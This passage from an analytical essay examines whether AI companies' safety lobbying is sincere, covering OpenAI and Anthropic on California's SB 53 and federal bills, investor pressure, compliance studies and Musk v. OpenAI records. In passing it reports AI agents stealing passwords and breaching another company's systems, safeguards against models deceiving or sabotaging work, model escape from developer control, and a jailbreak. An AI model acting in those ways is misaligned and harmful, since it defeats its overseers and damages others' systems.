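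Lehane warned about burdens on small firms and about liability that might drive them out of California, but he didn't name SB 53 or criticise any of its provisions. The final law largely met both concerns. It also let a state office accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, a small step towards what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI still did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. When OpenAI later described itself as a supporter of SB 53, Nathan Calvin, who had followed its conduct during the debate, called this "a little funny".

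In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that asks for that burden to be mandatory looks more sincere than one that asks for exemptions. However, OpenAI was already bearing that burden after the Hugging Face breach. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, also told Fortune that the requirements could form a "moat" against newer rivals.

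OpenAI's change of position also makes its future objections easier to judge. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that the company would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". By that standard, OpenAI can reject a bill only if it thinks the bill would be worse than nothing.

### What would replace the state laws?

A company that sincerely prefers national rules should want them in place before the state rules disappear. The ten-year moratorium on state AI rules proposed in 2025, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1, offered no federal safety standard in exchange. Anthropic lobbied against this bad rule even though it would have freed the company from state rules too. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to override state rules that year, without a strict national standard to replace them.

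By June 2026 OpenAI had made its support for preempting state laws on frontier safety conditional on having "a comprehensive federal framework in place" (OpenAI, 2026). Its proposed framework would require a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found two gaps in it: the agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline. Understaffing at the agency would therefore not delay releases. Unlike the bill OpenAI had backed in April, the proposal included liability for severe harm with no blanket exemption, but only as a general principle.

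That same month, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that offered a real standard. It would turn much of the three states' laws into federal law and require large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers every six months. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Some people who badly want AI regulation opposed the draft because of this restriction. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption of state laws would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do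 good.

Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Its own draft bill, which leaked in October, is hard to call rigorous. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

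Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things the company ultimately wants in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing AI were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but is not much reassured, because a draft shows legislators what a company would settle for.

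The requirement that a risk be imminent resembles one in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, in which the company wanted the state to act before any harm only in narrow cases. Its reason was that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. By October 2026, the two to three years Amodei had estimated were starting to run out, and he was calling on companies to slow down. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, but making it easier to block a dangerous model would be better evidence that its 2024 objections were about timing.

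## Do leaders, lobbyists and investors pull in different directions?

Anthropic's staff spent part of 2026 showing Congress a draft bill that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he had never read. If that is true, the contradiction critics saw need not have been one person's, because Amodei wrote the essays calling for strong rules and other people wrote the weaker bill.

If leaders, lobbyists and investors want different things, a company can act against its leaders' public statements without anybody lying. This explanation is also very convenient for the person in charge, so it matters who could have stopped the action and whether they tried.

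### How an organisation can contradict itself

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, managers often keep the procedure but don't make the work follow it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a school may require certified teachers and an approved curriculum, which officials can check, but rarely look at what happens in its classrooms. The head can describe the curriculum in good faith while a teacher, also in good faith, teaches something else.

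An AI company has similar divisions. Recruits and researchers read the chief executive's essays, legislators meet the lobbyists, and investors study the revenue forecasts. Each department learns what its own audience rewards, and may rarely have to explain itself to the other departments.

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that an organisation facing incompatible demands can satisfy some people with talk, others with decisions and others with action. Suppose a city's voters are split between drivers and people who want cleaner air. The council adopts an ambitious climate plan and widens the ring road. The plan makes the road easier to build, because the people most likely to oppose the road have already won something.

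If a company's words and actions are merely decoupled, they can differ in any way. Brunsson's theory of organised hypocrisy predicts that they move in opposite directions, with the strongest talk accompanying the least cautious action. OpenAI's record fits that prediction poorly, because Sam Altman's talk of safety and the company's support for regulation both weakened in 2025 and both recovered in September 2026. Decoupling fits better for the late summer of 2026, when OpenAI's letters to Massachusetts and its chief scientist's essay supported different positions.

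### Policy staff and trade associations

A lobbyist's job is to get a result the company can accept, so a lobbyist who wins a mild law has succeeded. Policy staff who own shares and know what their managers dislike may never suggest an idea that would delay the next model, even without being told to leave it out.

But some leaders do the lobbying themselves. On 7 December 2026 Amodei posted a long reply on X to an AI safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. A Chinese translation of the whole post appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei wrote that he had spent hours a day for several weeks on California's SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic had about 500 employees. He said he drafted alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter requesting amendments and called the governor. A division within the company therefore can't explain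 Anthropic's position on SB 1047.

A trade association's lobbying position can be even further from a company leader's own, because the association represents several companies. Suppose an association supports only rules that all five of its members accept, and the strictest rules those members would accept rate 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a 10-point scale. It will oppose any rule stricter than 2, although four of its members would accept a 5. Each of those four can truthfully say that its own position is more moderate than the association's.

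In July 2026, CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, sent a letter opposing a compulsory annual audit in Massachusetts. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Google wanted the letter or merely allowed it, but Google's leaders could still choose whether to remain in the association. Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases, and Shell left an American refiners' association in 2019 over climate policy. A company that remains a member after such a letter has at least decided that it can tolerate any disagreement.

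### The Brockmans' donation

OpenAI defends the $25 million that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave to Leading the Future by saying they gave it in a personal capacity. Rozen reported that Brockman's personal spokesperson declined to comment on the donations.

The defence is legally sound. People may spend their own money on politics without their employer's permission, and nothing in Rozen's account suggests that OpenAI asked for the gift. A company that could veto its employees' donations would have worrying power over them.

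The defence is less convincing on the question of influence. Unlike an engineer who gives $500 to a candidate, Brockman helps to run OpenAI and signed President Trump's safety agreement on its behalf. His fortune presumably depends heavily on the company, so a law that delayed its models would cost him money too. A candidate facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising has little reason to care whether the money came from OpenAI or its president.

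The gap between Brockman's money and OpenAI's lobbying is partly left over from OpenAI's earlier position, which complicates the charge of hypocrisy. When Leading the Future's backers launched it in 2025, OpenAI itself wanted federal law to override state AI laws, so Brockman's money and the company's lobbying had much the same aim. They diverged in 2026, as OpenAI began to back state bills and call for mandatory national rules.

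In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give Leading the Future another $25 million. The group would not comment. If Brockman withdrew because his views had changed, he may now agree with OpenAI's new policy. If OpenAI pressed him to withdraw because the donations were embarrassing, the company has more influence over his personal giving than its defence implies. Either way, the group lost the second $25 million but kept the first. Without spending anything, Brockman could have publicly asked it to stop opposing candidates who wanted mandatory audits.

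### What Anthropic's draft bill said

Anthropic can't attribute its draft bill to people acting in a personal capacity, because its staff wrote it. The bill developed from the Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the framework also covered "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments".

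Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main provisions. Besides being imminent and large enough, the risk that justified blocking a model had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Blocking it would then work as follows:

1. An evaluator, whom the developer could choose and pay, reports an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
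2. The department asks a federal court to block the model, and must make its own case for doing so.
3. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of *failing* to block the model. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

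Safety advocates compared it with Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that Trahan supported the discussion draft behind that bill because of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, one of Anthropic's own models.

Hashim criticized Anthropic's draft for letting evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act had standards and licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits under Anthropic's draft. Hashim also noted that the draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

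Both bills would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. But Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

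Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He said Anthropic had shown it to a few congressional offices that wanted to see the framework as a bill. He still thought federal law should override state law only in a narrow, "scalpel-like" way, and only in return for a very strong national standard. He said Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't constrain regulation.

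Cimino compared the power to block a model to emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace safety law lets a court order an immediate halt before hearing the employer. He wanted the same for AI, with the model withdrawn before the case is argued in court, because a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible.

### Does "I hadn't read it" show divided control?

In his December post, Amodei wrote that he had told his team to go ahead after the requests from Congress because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about its framework. He admitted that the team should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the wording on federal preemption was too broad. He had not read the draft because he didn't regard it as a major effort to pass a law. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

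EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that Amodei said the team had gone beyond its intended task. The full post is less harsh on the staff, describing a project that Amodei approved and mistakes for which he took ultimate responsibility.

There is some evidence of divided control. Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI in September, while the policy team was still circulating a text based on the June framework. He wrote that the team was also turning the essay's ideas into policy but that this took a long time. A chief executive can change position much faster than legislation can be drafted, which can take months, so lobbyists may often be promoting their leader's previous opinion.

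Delay doesn't explain the preemption wording, though, because Anthropic had wanted to protect state laws since before June. The wording looks more like the result of poor supervision, or of staff who were more willing than Amodei to trade state laws for a deal.

It explains the blocking procedure even less well, because Amodei still defends the principle behind it. In the same post, he argued that agencies with unlimited power to block models may end up approving more of them, since nobody makes them follow a rigorous process, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be stricter. This is possible, but a law could let an agency act at once and require it to justify the decision in court a few days later, which is roughly what Mowshowitz wanted. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, most of which Amodei says he wrote, Anthropic had also asked for narrow limits on state action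 before any harm occurred. On this point, the draft bill reflected Amodei's views fairly well.

Hashim argues that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile government, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Amodei had as much reason to want that protection as his lobbyists did, so this explanation could be true even if the company wasn't divided.

The statement that Amodei had not read the draft came more than seven weeks after the leak, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Even if it is true, a leader who doesn't read a bill can benefit if Congress accepts it and disown it if the public objects. It would also mean that Amodei apparently did not think a draft affecting three states' safety laws was important enough to read.

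The post made Amodei's position easier to check. He committed Anthropic to supporting internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and limits on pace when safety problems block progress. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He promised to take part personally in the coming negotiations, so it will be harder for him to say he didn't know what his staff were asking for.

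### Investors and the share offerings

Investors can affect a company's politics without going through its lobbyists. Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, did this by funding Leading the Future. OpenAI is not responsible for that money, though it may benefit from the results.

Investors don't always protect the companies they invest in. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, yet Techdirt reported that Amazon alerted the government before the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

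Amodei also said that an investor made extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright. He didn't name the investor or say whether they had put money into Anthropic. If the threats happened as he says, they failed, because Anthropic later gave the amended bill cautious approval.

Ordinary financial pressure probably matters more than threats. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. If investors want a return of 15% a year, a pause that delays all of the company's future profits by six months would reduce its value by about 7%, or roughly $60 billion, nearly as much as it had just raised. The loss would be larger if rivals used the six months to take its customers.

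A public share offering would add to this pressure. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing one in late 2026, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic had filed draft papers in early June. Outside shareholders can sell when a release is late, and employees can see every day in the share price what caution is costing them. Rozen noted that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits by slowing releases or forcing changes to products. A chief executive who asks for such requirements just before selling shares is therefore asking new investors to accept a lower return.

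Even the warnings can draw criticism. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the offering.

However, a public share offering makes it harder for a company to tell different audiences different things, which decoupling partly depends on. US law makes the company liable for materially misleading statements in the documents it uses to sell shares, so a leader who warns the public of catastrophe can't safely tell investors that the danger is small. Journalists, legislators and safety researchers can also read the prospectus.

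### Do only profit-maximising companies stay at the frontier?

Some AI safety advocates think a leader's intentions hardly matter. Training a frontier model costs so much that only technology giants and very large investors can pay for it. These funders have little reason to back a company that might withhold its model when a less cautious one would release it. Developers that put safety ahead of profit will therefore lose their funding and fall behind, until only profit-maximisers are left. On this view, a company's safety research survives as long as it is cheap, and its lobbyists will oppose any rule that would really constrain the company.

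OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the best evidence that a board with legal control of an AI company may still be unable to keep its staff and funding. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. However, the board never said that it dismissed Altman over safety, and many employees may simply have thought it had behaved badly.

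The argument goes too far in claiming that companies must *maximise* profit. If they had to, companies in the same market should take similar positions, but OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic supported. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic's lobbying against federal preemption was irritating White House officials when the company was worth about $60 billion. Anthropic also sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a dispute covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Investors nevertheless valued Anthropic at $900 billion that year. They may have judged that a principled reputation was good for business,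 or that growth mattered far more than a dispute with the government. Either way, Anthropic had room to take positions that a strict profit-maximiser might have avoided. None of these positions required it to stop training models for long, which would be a harder test of its investors' patience.

Some leaders have legal protection from their investors. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with 13% of the shares controls about 60% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in roughly this way, and could accept lower profits for the sake of safety without fear of dismissal. Meta has instead refused to sign the EU's code of practice and has paid for its own super PACs. A founder's voting control doesn't help safety if the founder isn't very worried about the risks.

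Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. OpenAI reorganised its business in the same form in October 2025, under a nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors. This legal form lets directors defend a costly delay but doesn't require one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sufficiently large stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, and they are unlikely to sue over profits being too high.

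Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares but can choose a majority of the board. This is stronger protection, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. The trustees would also face the problem OpenAI's board had in 2023, because they can replace a chief executive but can't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company.

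Demis Hassabis has the least formal power of these leaders. He runs Google DeepMind, but Google owns it and has its own lobbyists. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. When Hassabis says he would support a joint pause and Google lobbies against a state safety law, a divided company is a more believable explanation than it is for Amodei or Altman. Hassabis could still publicly disagree with Google's lobbying or threaten to leave, and Google would find him very hard to replace.

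## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

A fact helps tell the explanations apart only if one explanation makes it more likely than another does. If Demis Hassabis says nothing in public about Google's lobbying, he may agree with it, may have argued against it and lost, or may think one state's law doesn't matter much. His silence fits several of the explanations about equally well, so it is poor evidence for any of them.

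### Six things to look for

The last column of this table marks where the predictions differ most.

| Observation | Reputation | Race | Confidence | Policy disagreement | Divided company | Clearest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on all developers | Backs weak rules, or strong ones that will pass anyway | Backs them, including strict ones | Accepts audits, resists vetoes and pauses | Depends on the rule | Leader backs them, lobbyists resist | Reputation and race |
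| Legislators mend a rule's flaw | Finds a new objection | Backs it if it now covers rivals | Backs it if it no longer causes long delays | Backs it | Leader comes round before the lobbyists | Reputation and policy disagreement |
| Private statements | Less worried than public ones | Match, with much talk of rivals | Match, with a plan for solving the problem | Match, with the same objections | Match for each person, but people contradict each other | Reputation and the rest |
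| Safety spending that nobody sees | Low | Falls when the race is close | High | High | Depends on who controls the budget | Reputation and confidence |
| A serious incident | Announcements, then business as usual | Calls for joint limits | Less confidence, more acceptance of restraint | Backs a rule aimed at what went wrong | Safety staff gain influence | Small |
| A rival falls behind | No change | Slows down | No change | No change | Investors press for speed, safety staff for delay | Race and the rest |

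Private statements and undisclosed spending would be the best evidence on whether leaders endorse safety for the sake of their company's reputation, because neither can impress the public, but outsiders rarely learn about them for the same reason.

Serious incidents are easy to observe but do little to separate the explanations, because nearly any company would promise better safeguards after its models had broken into another company's computers. When OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 a month after the Hugging Face breach, it may have wanted to improve safety, hinder rivals, or both. Darren Kimura, the AI executive who had warned of a "moat", told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs and that young ones often can't, so it presumably knew the request would favour large firms. But the law's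 heaviest duties spare smaller companies, so most start-ups would not face those costs yet.

OpenAI also disclosed the breach without a legal duty to do so. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. The disclosure is weaker evidence of candour because Hugging Face had already gone to the police, so the story would probably have come out anyway. OpenAI's later conduct may be more informative. SB 53 requires California to revisit the law every year, and if OpenAI keeps asking for stricter rules after the embarrassment has faded, its requests will be harder to dismiss.

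Cases of a rival falling behind are rare, because leads at the frontier tend to be short. Anthropic's Mythos model may be the closest example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and wrote working attacks on them, for as little as $50 a run. The public got a successor with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, only in June 2026. If Anthropic was ahead, it used some of its lead to delay a wide release, as the race explanation predicts. But it kept developing new models, and any company with such an effective hacking tool would have legal reasons to restrict it.

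The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. A rival that was racing only out of fear of Anthropic could have slowed down during that time. No rival is known to have done so, but this is weak evidence against the race explanation, because the models still existed inside Anthropic and 19 days is very short.

### Weighing evidence with invented numbers

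All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the reputation, race and confidence explanations are equally likely at the start, and leave the other two aside. We then learn that a company has funded opposition to rules that would bind every developer. The chance of this is 0.6 under the reputation explanation, 0.2 under the race explanation and 0.4 under the confidence explanation.

We update by multiplying each explanation's probability by the chance of the new fact if that explanation is true, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. Later we learn that the same company has paused training at great cost, which has a chance of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under the three explanations.

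| | Reputation | Race | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of funding opposition | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After learning of the funding | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Chance of a costly pause | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After learning of the pause | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The funding alone would suggest that the company cared mainly about its image, but the pause alone would suggest the opposite, so knowing about both leaves us almost as uncertain as before.

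The chance of a pause under each explanation depends on the circumstances. If a company had to pause because its agents had stolen its passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the chance might be 0.9 under every explanation. The percentages would then stay at 50, 17 and 33.

They also depend on which explanations we include. Suppose we add sincere policy disagreement at the start, make it as likely as each of the others, and give it a 0.5 chance of leading to the funding. The funding then raises the probability of the reputation explanation only to 35%, because sincere disagreement explains the same behaviour nearly as well.

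If a company has a 0.6 chance of funding opposition under the reputation explanation, it must have a 0.4 chance of not funding it, compared with 0.8 under the race explanation. If the company doesn't fund opposition, we should therefore lower our estimate for the reputation explanation from 33% to 22%. A critic who treats opposition to a bill as proof of bad faith, and support for it as a clever pose, makes a common mistake, because an explanation that fits both outcomes isn't supported by either.

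A single private document could shift the probabilities more than both public facts together. One example would be a memo in which a chief executive tells lobbyists that the warnings are only for recruiting. Suppose a proper search of the files would find such a memo 20% of the time if the reputation explanation were true, and 1% of the time under each of the others. Finding it would raise the probability of the reputation explanation from 30% to 90%. Not finding it would lower that probability only to 26%, because most people with such a motive would never write it down.

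### Have companies kept their promises?

Keeping a promise when it is inconvenient is evidence of sincerity, so the companies' record on promises should help tell the explanations apart. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of that record. Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, had signed eight commitments to the Biden administration. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting models' limitations.

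The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole group settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. OpenAI did not get the points for reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses.

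Protection of model weights had the worst result, with eleven companies scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores described. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good security but keep the details secret.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the study measures disclosure as much as conduct. That limits its use here, because a company that cared only about its reputation would also publish plenty of documents. OpenAI, for example, got the point for advancing AI safety research in a period when, according to Fortune, it was withholding promised computing power from its Superalignment team. The researchers could not count Fortune's report against OpenAI because it came from the press.

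OpenAI and Anthropic also didn't earn the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which only Google and the start-up Inflection received. This indicator comes closest to measuring safety work that outsiders can't see, but the White House never defined "empowering", and the researchers had to judge it from the companies' own descriptions.

We also don't know what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first group to sign met 69% of the indicators on average, and the second group met 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report within about six months what they have done about each promise, so that people can see what has changed.

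The Future of Life Institute covered more recent conduct in its July 2026 index and gave lower marks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and an absolute scale. This table sets its grades beside the White House scores:

| Company | White House indicators met, to end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
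| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F |

"Existential safety" means readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The report has a few small inconsistencies. For example, its text says no company scores above C- in this area, but no grade on its scorecard is above D+.

The institute concluded that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that their stated commitments did not reliably predict what they did. It left Anthropic off that list but named it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having weakened or dropped promises to pause. The rhetoric it described was reassuring. A company that reassures people and then behaves carelessly fits the reputation explanation well, but the index is weaker evidence about why leaders would issue alarming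 warnings.

There are good reasons not to treat the grades as neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 call to ban superintelligence for the time being. Another is the company's position on safety laws, so the grades aren't independent evidence of whether its lobbying matches its conduct. Mistral, a French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

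The index also relies on companies' official reports being true. It includes only evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the Hugging Face breach or OpenAI's calls for stricter rules in August and September.

The companies' answers to the institute's questionnaire may be more useful than the grades, because some of them are unflattering. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body if tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release. It also said it had published its safety framework but that implementation was still "in progress", while Google DeepMind said its own was fully implemented. OpenAI's answer is less impressive but could be more honest. xAI, which had answered in earlier years, didn't reply.

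### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

OpenAI's description of its framework as unfinished matters because of a dispute that began in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The company's Preparedness Framework appeared to require special safeguards for such a model, even for internal use, in case it deceived people or sabotaged their work.

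Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. SB 53 had taken effect a month earlier, so OpenAI could have faced millions of dollars in fines for breaking its own framework.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

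But OpenAI admitted in the same report that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It also treated the two abilities differently:

- OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had High cyber capability, but it assumed so as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out.
- It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy with a robust test either, but in that case it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

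One of its own findings suggests that the second judgment is optimistic. Government testers observed the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That may not be what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but it is a reason to run a proper test before deciding.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the documents, wrote on X that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

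In OpenAI's favour, it published its interpretation when it released the model, and a company trying to hide a breach might have said nothing. It had also started monitoring its internal use of such models five months earlier. But OpenAI says it reviewed the models' activity only after it happened, so the monitoring could not prevent harm and would not have met the framework's standard.

The dispute is much better evidence about the framework than about motives. A company that can decide what a rule means after the rule has been triggered is not very constrained by it. But leaders worried about image, afraid of rivals or confident that the model was safe would all be tempted by the interpretation that allowed the launch.

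Internal messages from before the model reached the threshold could help distinguish between these possibilities. If OpenAI's safety staff had always understood the rule as the company now describes it, the rule was probably just badly drafted. If they had asked for the safeguards and a manager had overruled them, the manager's stated reason would be very informative.

In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard. The breach involved later, more capable models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. But it shows that models working unsupervised for days had become a practical danger within six months.

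### What private records show

Musk v. OpenAI has produced more private records about AI leaders than any other case. Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the trial began in Oakland in April 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The records made public include emails between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, entries from Brockman's diary, and texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The Verge's list of exhibits.

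In 2024, OpenAI itself released one of the most revealing emails, to answer Musk's accusations. Sutskever had written to the other founders in January 2016, when OpenAI was a few weeks old and publicly committed to sharing its research, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He worried that somebody unscrupulous could use shared research to build an unsafe system. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, partly "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

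This email supports two explanations. Sutskever's private fear of unsafe AI matched what the founders were saying in public, which counts against the idea that they made up the danger for an audience. But he also saw a public principle partly as a way to attract staff, as the reputation explanation would predict.

Another email supports the race explanation. In September 2017, during an argument over who would control OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they didn't want to put Musk in a position to create one either. So OpenAI's founders were privately afraid of a rival years before they had a product to protect from regulation. But the argument over control also gave everyone a motive to describe the other candidates as dangerous.

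In a 2017 diary entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. People have little reason to pose in a diary, so we can take the wish as sincere. But someone can want a fortune and also fear AI, and we can't tell from a passing thought which would matter more to him if the two conflicted.

The testimony was mostly about whether the two men were honest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Sutskever, from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and from Helen Toner, its former director. The lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman owned a stake, such as the fusion firm Helion. When a lawyer told Altman that business associates had called him a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies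 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Musk's own record came under attack too. He presented himself in court as a defender of AI safety, but OpenAI argued that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he thought he could control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over safety, KTVU reported.

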